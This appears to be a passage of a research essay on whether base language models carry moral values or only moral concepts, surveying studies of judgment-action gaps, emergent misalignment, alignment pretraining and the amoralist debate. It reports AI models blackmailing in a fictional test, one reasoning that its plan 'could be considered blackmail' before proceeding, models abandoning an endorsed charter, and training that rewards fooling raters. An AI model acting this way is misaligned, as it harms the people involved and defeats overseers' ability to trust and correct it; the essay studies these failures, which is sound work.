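OLMo-3's two figures are almost identical, but Reblitz-Richardson warns against concluding that the gap came from pretraining and survived post-training. Reblitz-Richardson calls the base figure descriptive because the base model had to answer in plain text, the format that reversed some chat models' gaps. After OLMo-3's first stage of post-training, its gap with nothing at stake was −0.019 in plain text but 0.033 in its chat format. The format alone shifted the gap by 0.052, about three times the base model's excess of 0.017. That excess therefore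 describes how the base model answers in plain text, and we can't use it as a baseline for measuring what post-training changed.

A gap between a base model's moral judgments and the behavior it writes is also compatible with excellent moral knowledge. People sometimes falsify a figure to save their jobs, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to a falsified figure in an account of what somebody did than in advice about what somebody should do.

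The incentive also shifted the base model's judgments, more than half as much as it shifted its choices. On the 192 scenarios that both versions of OLMo-3 could answer in plain text, the incentive raised the base model's probability of the wrong option by 0.049 when it chose what to do and by 0.030 when it judged.

The two post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 provide a better comparison because they share the same pretrained weights and answered in their own chat formats. Meta's version has a clear excess, while Tulu 3 has no detectable excess, so pretraining alone doesn't determine whether the finished model acts on its judgment. The excesses are all small. By comparison, A exceeded J by 0.50 to 0.62 when a system prompt ordered the post-trained models to take the wrong option.

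The gap looks larger on scenarios that tempt the OLMo-3 chat model, a subset selected using its own choices. In 19% of these scenarios, and in 10% of their twins, the model usually took an option it had judged wrong. The interval for the difference runs from 0 to 19 percentage points, so this result is less certain than the ones based on probabilities.

Prompting a model to reason about what is at stake can make it act on its moral judgment. Such reasoning cut the probability of the wrong option by 28% in OLMo-3 and by 70% in Meta's Llama, compared with restating the situation at similar length. However, reasoning seems to favour following stated rules over preventing harm. In a separate set of 264 scenarios where obeying an approval rule would let an absent person come to harm, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect that person in 54% of cases without reasoning, but in only 25% after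 reasoning.

### A moral classifier attached to a game player

Researchers can also build the connection between judgment and action. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) did this for an agent that plays text adventure games. They went through the source code of 25 games, marked the actions that harm others, and rated their severity from 1 to 3, with murder at 3 and theft at 2.

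The agent had two parts. A version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on records of people playing such games, proposed actions. A second network learned by trial and error which actions earned points, and gave each one a value, Q. The team then added RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on the commonsense scenarios in ETHICS, which scored each proposed action for immorality:

new value = Q − 10 if the immorality score is above a threshold, and Q otherwise

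A penalty of 10 is large enough to rule out nearly every action that the classifier condemns. The results were as follows:

| Player | Harm to others per episode | Share of remaining points earned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's proposals | 2.75 | 0.88 |
| Agent trained only on points | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Same agent with the moral classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| Same agent with the human annotations | 0.13 | 3.52 |
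| Human expert | 14.12 | 100.0 |

The classifier reduced harm by 39% and barely lowered the agent's score. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, but its figures support 39%.) Two of the 25 games account for about half of the total reduction. The agents earned less than 4% of the available points, and the classifier might lower a better player's score more. In the experts' solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent that got further would more often have to choose between points and good conduct.

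Moral knowledge affected the agent's conduct only after the researchers connected it to the choice of action. GPT-2 can roughly rank acts from bad to good, but the original agent still did slightly more harm than random choice, perhaps partly because it got further in the games. The classifier's output counted against an action only because the researchers gave it a minus sign in the formula, and a plus sign would have steered the agent toward theft and murder. Similarly, in the work on internal representations, someone has to choose which way to steer a network along a moral direction.

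Once the connection was in place, most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's mistakes, since human annotations reduced harm almost to zero with the same penalty. Some of the classifier's skill came from nearly 14,000 human labels, so the experiment doesn't show how well pretraining alone would have worked.

### Bad conduct after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on one task can change its behavior far beyond that task. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on answers that contained insecure code. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to unrelated prompts, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational.

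The educational version is a useful control because its code is also insecure but has a legitimate purpose. If the training had simply damaged the models, both versions should have had similar effects. The models seem to have generalised from the sort of assistant that would give unsafe code to an unsuspecting user, which required some of the moral knowledge that the earlier experiments measured.

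The size of the effect varies widely. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment scores after training on insecure code in all four model families it tested, including the large Qwen3-235B. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites a study that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in the smaller Qwen3-32B. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. It also reports that the usual tests can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability.

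There is much less evidence about true base models. Several studies, including *Persona-Model Collapse*, use "base" to mean a chat model before the extra fine-tuning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* provides some indirect evidence. It found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (a correlation of −0.60), and it cites an earlier finding that the activations of misaligned models move toward those of base models. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore partly undo post-training. This can't be the whole explanation, because a base model contains many characters, most of them not malicious. The paper also acknowledges that the correlation could arise because some models are generally more sensitive to fine-tuning.

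### Moral judgment in misaligned models

If fine-tuning made a model bad by destroying its knowledge of right and wrong, its moral judgments should get worse along with its conduct. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested something close to this. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate themselves.

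On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of the models' worst responses averaged 0.71 after the trivia training and 0.39 after the code training. The models rated their own harmfulness at 0.62 and 0.36, respectively. After retraining, the self-ratings fell to 0.14 and 0.23. Across all 15 versions, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79. The misaligned models therefore still used the word "harmful" for roughly the conduct that people would call harmful.

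The trivia result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model trained to answer questions wrongly may call itself harmful because it would have answered "harmless" before that training. This objection applies less to the code models, but their self-ratings were also lower. And rating oneself is a different task from judging what a customer or a hospital clerk did.

Betley and colleagues' misaligned models scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which was lower than the original model's score. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that lost no meaningful accuracy on TruthfulQA and gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions only 0.1% of the time, yet still sometimes misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training data. Since the same weights produced both kinds of behaviour, the misbehaviour can't have required losing the knowledge that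 TruthfulQA tests. That knowledge is mostly factual, but the same could easily be true of moral knowledge.

*Emergent Alignment* (2026) reduced emergent misalignment by having the model judge whether its own actions were ethical and using its answers as part of the training signal. This would be hard to explain if the model's judgments had deteriorated as much as its conduct. As in Jiminy Cricket, the judgments improved conduct once researchers used them to guide it. The most likely explanation is that moral judgment largely survives emergent misalignment, though a standard moral benchmark given before and after the fine-tuning would be more direct evidence than any of these results.

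### Changing the pretraining text about AI

Experiments on pretraining data can show whether a base model's inclinations come from what it has read about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly. The base models then answered 4,174 questions in which an AI assistant chooses between a good and a bad action. They chose the bad action this often, in per cent:

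| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Bad AI conduct added | 51 | 40 |
| Good AI conduct added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text only slightly favored the good action. Documents about good conduct had a large effect, even on questions that none of them covered. The filter removed text about AI but left text about human morality in, so the filtered model had probably learned about as much as the ordinary one about what people condemn. Its choices were still better, which suggests they depended partly on expectations about how AI systems behave. The prompt told the models they were an AI assistant, and the documents changed what that character was likely to do.

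Some of the difference remained after post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about good conduct. Tice and colleagues also report that their approach did not prevent emergent misalignment. They didn't ask the models which action was right, so we can't tell whether the documents changed the models' judgments as well as their choices.

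The effect has not carried over well to more realistic tests. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model the size of o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, followed by reasoning training without any safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, documents about AI behaving well still improved results and documents about AI misbehaviour still worsened them, though the differences were smaller. In conversations and agent tasks, there was no consistent difference between models trained on the two kinds of documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaviour did better. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI misbehaviour may make later training more effective by drawing attention to the subject.

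### Endorsing a principle without following it

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured both what their models endorsed and what the models did. They invented a shipping office where a dispatcher assigns crews to trading trips. Under the office's charter, each trip goes to a qualified crew with the fewest trips that year, whatever it costs. The rival aim is to maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a base model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents, mostly about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then gave it ordinary instruction training. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same crew.

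When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. But its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the charter's clauses, and they stated a preference for following rules over making a profit about as often as before.

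This is a clear case of stated values failing to govern conduct. The result is less surprising than it looks from the numbers, because only the 164 exceptions showed what to do when the two aims conflicted. The other 98% of the examples gave no information about which aim mattered. Even so, the documents had described the charter at great length, and a model whose conduct depended on the principle it endorsed should have been harder to redirect. The same change had a smaller effect in the other direction, reducing profit-seeking from 92% to 46% in a model trained on documents about profit. Most conditions also had only one training run, and the charter is an invented set of rules with little connection to the moral knowledge in the original pretraining data.

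The team saw a similar split when they trained with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. A model that reasoned in writing often considered the charter and sometimes quoted phrases it could have learned only from the documents before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that principles and conduct could also improve together. They trained a base model on documents about Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and on stories about AI systems behaving well. After brief chat training, the rate of blackmail in a fictional test fell from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, though both could result from how many documents each model had trained on.

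Without such training, a model could recognise the problem and still go ahead. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that its plan "could be considered blackmail", then put its assigned goal first. Kutasov and colleagues think the earlier safety training had not covered situations like this, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves.

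They also tested whether better judgment leads to better conduct in the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in the tests reduced bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples included more ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, almost eliminated the behaviour. Advising someone else is close to the judging half of Reblitz-Richardson's test, so here better judgment carried over to conduct. The conversations could also have taught the model what sort of character the assistant is, which would affect both judgment and conduct.

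The experiments differ most in what the later training rewarded. In the shipping office experiment, later training included examples that contradicted the principle, and the model's conduct followed the examples. In Anthropic's experiment, later reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, and the improvement persisted. Even neutral training may weaken what the documents taught. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning after training on about 3,000 documents that linked AI with compassion for animals, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples. The test graded written reasoning, so the result shows that the model's expressed values faded, but not whether its conduct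 changed.

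## Are values already present, or only the concepts?

The experiments on conduct suggest that later training can connect a model's moral knowledge to its behaviour, but that the connection doesn't always form or last. Some researchers expect it to form fairly easily. Their argument has four premises:

1. Base models predict human moral judgments well.
2. They do so with internal concepts that later training can use.
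3. A little training can make a model's behaviour depend on those concepts.
4. Training will pick out those concepts, and not a nearby substitute such as whatever human raters approve of.

If all four are true, ordinary post-training should tend to give a model roughly human values. The argument doesn't require the latent-values reading. A base model with no inclination toward kindness could still become a kind assistant if it has the concept and training picks it out. An existing inclination would make this easier.

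### Good predictions and good imitations

The first premise has strong support for everyday cases, but the benchmarks may make those cases too easy. Kilov and colleagues point out that tests rely heavily on prepackaged scenarios that highlight the morally relevant details. On these scenarios, the post-trained models they tested generally did better than non-experts. When the relevant details were mixed in with many irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people. For example, a model may correctly classify keeping extra change as dishonest but miss the cashier's mistake in a long account of a shopping trip.

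That is mainly a failure to notice, and a more capable model may notice more. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that current models, which are post-trained, are much closer to some aspects of moral competence than most people believe.

A model could also give good verdicts by imitating moral reasoning without understanding it. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem and propose adversarial tests to expose it. According to UAB Reporter, researchers could write questions that no model has seen and for which the familiar answer is wrong. One proposed case combines artificial insemination with unusual family relationships, and a model that relied on resemblance to familiar cases might condemn it as incest. Researchers could also repeat each scenario in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether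 they replied in their own words or chose from a list.

This kind of inconsistency is harder to interpret in a base model. A new format can suggest a different author, so the model may be correctly predicting what two different people would write. A fair test would keep the implied author fixed and change only the facts of the case.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes the facsimile problem slightly differently, as imitation by a model that lacks stable underlying commitments. A base model that writes honest clerks and swindlers equally well has no stable commitment to honesty, but it may understand honesty very well. Tests of understanding could therefore support the first two premises without providing much evidence about the other two.

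### From concepts to conduct

The second premise requires concepts that are specific enough to be useful. Liga and colleagues found that much the same parts of a network produce judgments about cruelty and about bad manners. Moral content in the examples of bad manners does not explain this overlap, because annotators gave the pairs about other norms an average moral rating of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.8 for the moral pairs. If post-training only strengthens a general sense of "better", the finished model might value tact and prudence as much as honesty, which would matter when lying is prudent.

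But the same models could also identify which standard applied, so they contain the information needed to separate honesty from tact. If people also judge morality with a general capacity for evaluation, using that capacity doesn't stop them from caring about honesty in particular.

There is good evidence that a little training can have a large effect. A hundred labels can produce a useful moral classifier, and training on Anthropic's documents and stories greatly reduced blackmail in a fictional test. However, a little training can also make a model behave worse, as emergent misalignment shows, and later training can undo earlier gains.

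*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examined the effects of training compassion for animals into a model before post-training. Fine-tuning on helpfulness data then lowered the model's compassion scores to 1.12 standard deviations below those of the base model, which had no compassion training. After fine-tuning on coding data, its scores did not differ significantly from the base model's. The coding data may also have weakened the compassion training, because a model that had kept it should presumably have scored higher than the base model.

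The paper suggests that fine-tuning may suppress such values without destroying them, in which case they could be easy to restore. Developers also choose the order of training, so they could teach values last or throughout. The premise therefore still holds, but only in the sense that training *can* connect behaviour to moral concepts. Later training may still break that connection.

### Wentworth's window

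The fourth premise is the most doubtful. John Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment By Default* states the condition this premise needs. Wentworth starts by noting that predictive power alone is not enough. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would in some sense contain that person's values, but nobody would know where to find them.

Neural networks seem to learn simple representations of some concepts. Many have a single neuron or direction that responds to trees, although they were trained only to predict. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that still matters at a distance. Someone across a field is affected by the presence of a tree but not by the position of each cell in its leaves. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction will end up with a similarly simple representation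 of human values. Wentworth later clarified that this figure concerned the things people care about, and was less sure whether "human values" is itself a natural abstraction.

If developers then train such a network on human feedback, which is only a rough guide to what people value, it may be easiest for the network to use the representation of values it already has. For this to work, the feedback must fit human values well enough but be too noisy for the network to learn the process that produced it. Wentworth calls this range a window and accepts that it may not exist. Wentworth estimates a 10 to 20% chance of success if the simple representation exists, about 10% overall in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term.

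A calculation with invented numbers shows why the kind of noise matters. Suppose raters judge whether replies are honest and get 5% of them wrong, always because they fall for confident excuses. A model that uses the concept of honesty will mispredict those labels, while a model that has learned what fools the raters will predict them all. The second model saves

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29 bits per label

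If learning what fools raters takes 200 bits more than using the concept of honesty, honesty stops being the better overall explanation of the labels after about 700 of them. If the raters' mistakes were random, no model could predict them, and honesty would remain the better explanation with any number of labels.

But pretraining has already taught a base model what people approve of and how they can be deceived, so the extra information needed to model raters may be closer to 20 bits than 200. Training would then favor the substitute after about 70 labels. A critic of the essay raised a similar problem, asking why a network wouldn't already contain many representations that fit the feedback better than human values do.

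Part of Wentworth's answer is that developers can try many training methods and keep the ones that seem to work. This would remove crude failures, but it can't detect a model that has learned to look good, and Wentworth names deception as the main way the plan would fail. Stopping training early might help if the concept of honesty comes first and knowledge of the raters' weaknesses improves the fit only later. Wentworth also argues that success would be unusually valuable because the model would pursue a basically correct version of human values instead of an approximation.

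### Barnett's argument about specifying values

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett made a more limited argument about GPT-4, a post-trained model. He aimed it at Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. The three had often stressed how hard it is to specify what people value. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her.

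Barnett argues that GPT-4 made this problem look easier. He distinguishes understanding human values from having an explicit function that measures how good an outcome is. A system that only understood values might lie about them or stay silent. But anybody can ask GPT-4 how good an outcome is, and Barnett judged its answers nearly as reliable as an ordinary person's. Developers could therefore use those answers as a reward when training another system. Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that the three critics had expected AI to be unable to understand them.

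Yudkowsky replied that predicting what people will approve of had never seemed to be the hard part for a superintelligence. In his view, the hard part is shaping what the system prefers. Putting anything into a system's preferences is unreliable, and the complexity of human values matters because it makes this problem worse. Bensinger asked how a good judge would help. He argued that a programmer can also write a short instruction to phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and nobody thinks this brings us much closer to safe AI.

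Barnett's answer to Bensinger is reasonable, because a stranger can't grade millions of outcomes during training. Jiminy Cricket attached a moral classifier to a game-playing agent and showed on a small scale that a judge can be useful.

Soares's objection is harder to meet. Soares thinks it is easy to know that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but much harder to identify something that remains worth pursuing when a very powerful system pursues it as hard as it can. The agent in Jiminy Cricket was too weak to search for its judge's mistakes, but a stronger one might find outcomes that the judge rates highly even though people would hate them. Barnett accepts that we would still need ways to supervise systems more capable than ourselves, and to make a system adopt the goal it is trained on.

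Barnett is right that a usable judge is progress, but it leaves most of the critics' problem unsolved. Barnett's argument also applies less well to base models than to GPT-4, because it depends on getting a clear answer by asking, and direct questions often fail to bring out what a base model knows. Pretraining seems to supply most of the judge's knowledge, while careful prompting or post-training makes that knowledge easier to use.

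### What people say and what they would endorse

Part of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". The term can mean what people say when asked about their values or about particular cases, or it can mean what they would endorse if they knew more and had thought for much longer. Yudkowsky calls one version of the second idea "coherent extrapolated volition". GPT-4 is evidence of progress on the first, but someone who means the second will see much less progress, because working out what people would conclude after long reflection may be as hard as making new scientific discoveries.

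Barnett replies that the first meaning is enough for many purposes. A system with a limited task, such as finding a treatment for a disease, needs to know that it must not harm patients, but it doesn't need a complete account of the good. This reply seems right for systems whose tasks stay within ordinary experience, but weaker for a system that would reshape society.

Soares thinks the best approach is probably an indirect one, in which designers point a system at the results of human reflection without trying to describe those results. But a language model's picture of how people reflect might contain small errors that grow over a long chain of reasoning. Soares also predicted that if developers trained a next-generation model only on text from before 1990 and asked it what superintelligent machines should do, it would not come up with an indirect proposal like this by itself. Soares considered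 this only a rough test of the relevant ability, but its advantage is that the model couldn't simply repeat somebody else's answer.

Almost all the evidence about base models concerns the first meaning. ETHICS kept only cases on which people agreed, and human ratings measure what people think now. A base model trained only on text from 1750 would probably have predicted that most writers accepted slavery. It might also have predicted the arguments of the few who condemned it, but predicting both sides doesn't show which one people would support after later reflection.

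### Whether early learning favours good values

In a 2023 essay arguing that AI is easy to control, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions. They therefore expect models to acquire good values before they are able to do catastrophic damage. They estimate the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

One critic objected that their examples concern evaluating actions and grasping a simple moral rule, which is different from caring about either. The checkpoint studies support both sides. Moral distinctions appear very early in OLMo's pretraining, but so do directions for evil characters. Learning a concept early therefore doesn't make a model favour it, and later training can draw on a concept of cruelty as readily as one of kindness.

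Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objects that even if there were an easy technical way to control AI, competition and poor coordination could still lead to a takeover.

Optimists can ask in turn how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Nobody has a test for reading motives directly from a network, so confident denials need evidence too. Another participant in the debate over Barnett's argument suggested that current models do care about people's preferences in some sense, and that the real problem is making powerful systems care robustly. A system that cared robustly would have no competing aims, would apply its concern correctly in new situations, and would keep that concern even under much stronger pressure to achieve results.

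This framing is useful for chat models. It supports the optimists less when applied to base models, because a base model's choices change with the character it is writing. If those choices count as caring, then the model cares about being honest in one document and about committing fraud in the next.

### The amoralist

Philosophers have long argued about a similar gap in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) notes that someone who judges that she should keep a promise is normally moved to keep it, and if she decides that helping a stranger matters more, her motivation normally changes too. The test case is the amoralist, an apparently rational person who makes moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them.

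The philosopher Michael Smith set out three claims that are each plausible but hard to hold together, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) presents as a central puzzle:

- Moral judgments express beliefs.
- Moral judgments motivate.
- Beliefs don't motivate without a desire.

People who reject the second claim are called externalists. They think the amoralist is possible, so a base model could correctly judge that the customer was dishonest without being at all inclined to be honest. Noncognitivists reject the first claim. They think a sincere moral judgment expresses an attitude such as a desire, so a system with no such attitudes makes no sincere moral judgments, however good its predictions are.

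Optimists should find the most comfort in rejecting the third claim. Some philosophers hold that moral belief can motivate by itself, and that people who aren't moved to act lack understanding. If that were true of language models, better understanding should bring better conduct. But this is hard to believe of base models, which can write a convincing swindler because they understand what honest people expect.

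Internalists, who accept the second claim, have a well-known reply to the amoralist. R. M. Hare argued that such a person uses moral words in inverted commas, so when he calls an act "wrong", he means that other people call it wrong. This describes a base model's verdict well, since the verdict is a prediction of the word that the implied author would use. Another proposal is that individuals can be amoralists but a whole community cannot, because moral judgment is meant to motivate people. A base model would fit this view too, because it learned its moral language from a community that mostly does care about morality.

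Internalism therefore can't show that base models have values. It implies that a model that truly makes moral judgments is motivated by them, at least when nothing interferes. But we would need to know whether the model is motivated before we could tell whether it truly makes moral judgments.

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives an empirical reason to think that moral concepts and values might develop together. Railton defines ethical sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. Artificial systems might learn these features from human interaction, much as networks learn grammar from text. General intelligence may also depend partly on the ability to build and sustain shared practices, in which case removing ethical responsiveness would damage other abilities. Psychopaths, for example, tend to have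 problems with attention, impulse control and predicting harm to themselves.

However, Railton points out that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, though they exploit communities that others sustain. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what both manipulative and decent people write, so it rewards detecting ethical features but doesn't particularly reward responding to them as a decent person would. Railton's argument seems more relevant to later training in which AI systems have to cooperate over long periods.

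The ordinary pattern also suggests a test that doesn't require settling the philosophical question. Researchers could change a model's moral judgment many times, with new facts or arguments, and check whether its choices change in the same direction even when an incentive favors the opposite choice. A model that passed would have something that works like moral motivation.

### Predictions of the two readings

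For this purpose it helps to define a value by what a model does. Brazilek and Tidmarsh treat compassion as a property that makes a model consistently choose actions that create welfare and avoid harm, across many kinds of situation. The latent-values reading then predicts at least a weak tendency of this sort before post-training, while the available-concepts reading predicts none. They also differ in other ways:

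| Test | Latent values | Available concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of a base model when the prompt leaves the character open | Consistently lean toward the kinder option | Follow whichever characters the prompt makes likely |
| Training on matched examples of kindness and cruelty | Cruelty takes more examples | Both take about the same number |
| Later training on unrelated tasks | Kind conduct tends to persist or return | Conduct drifts toward whatever the new data favour |
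| Moral judgment after training toward cruelty | Tends to get worse along with conduct | Can remain accurate |

The first test is not decisive, because a model that only averages over possible authors will also lean toward kindness if kind characters are more common in the training text. Researchers would need to check whether the model still leans that way when the prompt makes cruel and kind characters equally likely. Nguyen's finding that base models have little or no preference for harmless tasks is evidence against a strong inclination, but not against a weak one that appears only in some situations.

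The last test depends on how closely a model's conduct should follow its judgment under the latent-values reading. People can do what they know is wrong, and a model with real but weak values might do the same. Accurate moral judgment in a misaligned model is therefore easier to explain under the available-concepts reading, but it doesn't refute the latent-values reading.

### Whether cruelty costs as much as kindness

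The second test in the table is the most direct. Researchers would train copies of one base model on examples of kind or cruel conduct, matched for topic, length and difficulty, and count how many examples each copy needs before it behaves in the same way in new situations:

cost ratio = examples needed for cruelty / examples needed for kindness

A ratio of 1 would suggest that training can use either concept with equal ease. A higher ratio would suggest that something in the base model favours kindness, but it could reflect how common kind characters are in the text.

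An idealised calculation shows how to separate the explanations. Suppose the model starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a kind character, and each training example is three times as likely to come from its own type of character as from the other. Two kind examples raise the odds of kindness to 81 to 1. Reaching 81 to 1 in favour of cruelty takes six cruel examples, so the ratio of cruel to kind examples is 3. As the target odds rise, both counts grow by the same amount, so the difference stays at four examples and the ratio approaches 1. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this formula exactly, but a ratio that remained high after hundreds of examples would be much better evidence for latent values than a small head start would be.

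No study seems to have run this test on a base model, but several come close. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, compares aligning a model with undoing that alignment. It defines inverse alignment as using a second dataset to bring an aligned model back to within a small distance of the original:

distance(model after reversal, original model) ≤ ε, where the second dataset is much smaller than the first

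The paper calls a model elastic if a simple procedure can do this. The small second dataset is part of the definition, so the evidence has to come from the experiments. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training to reverse alignment consistently had a lower loss than training to create it, so the reversal was easier to fit. Models trained on more aligned examples did better at first but deteriorated faster when fine-tuned on bad ones. Larger models also lost their alignment faster at the start.

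These results favour the view that pretraining gives models the concepts but not the values, because if it strongly inclined them toward human values, we might expect alignment to be the easier direction. But the experiments compare moving a model away from its pretrained behaviour with moving it back, and an unaligned model is not necessarily cruel. Much of alignment training teaches a model to answer questions helpfully, which a base model may fail to do without any malice. Training a base model to be consistently cruel would also move it away from its pretrained behaviour, and might meet the same resistance.

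*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses training data that would suit the equal-cost test much better. The data consists of 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. The team fine-tuned models on only correct answers, only harmful answers, or mixtures of the two. For one model, they tried nine shares of harmful answers between 1% and 99%. Because the questions and their order stayed the same, differences between the models can't come from the topic. The team also repeated some runs with different random seeds to measure how much results vary by chance.

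To adapt this design, researchers would need to start from a base model, because a chat model already gives mostly correct advice and would have little left to learn about giving it. Subtly bad medical advice is also not quite the same as cruelty, since an incompetent adviser might give it with good intentions. For the study's second topic, risky financial advice, only the risky answers were public, so another model wrote the prudent ones. The team matched the two sets for length and tone, but other differences in style could still make one set easier to learn.

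The pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues may be the best existing evidence on base models. On the questions that the added documents covered, documents about good AI conduct had about nine times as large an effect, in log-odds, as documents about bad conduct. The latent-values reading predicts this asymmetry.

There are other explanations, though. The ordinary text probably already contained a lot about AI misbehaving, since the model made better choices when it was trained without any discussion of AI. More documents on the same theme may have added little. The model trained on these extra documents also did about as well as guessing, so it may have learned nothing from them that was useful for these questions, rather than learning about bad conduct and resisting it.

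The shipping office experiment by Baines and colleagues points the other way, because a small share of contradictory examples reduced charter-following much more than profit-seeking. The charter was fairer to the crews, but following an invented rule is a poor stand-in for kindness, and a model may find the cheapest crew easier to identify than the one the charter requires. A test of whether two opposite habits are equally hard to learn would therefore also need matched pairs with no moral content, such as formal and casual replies, to show how much the difficulty differs when neither habit is better.
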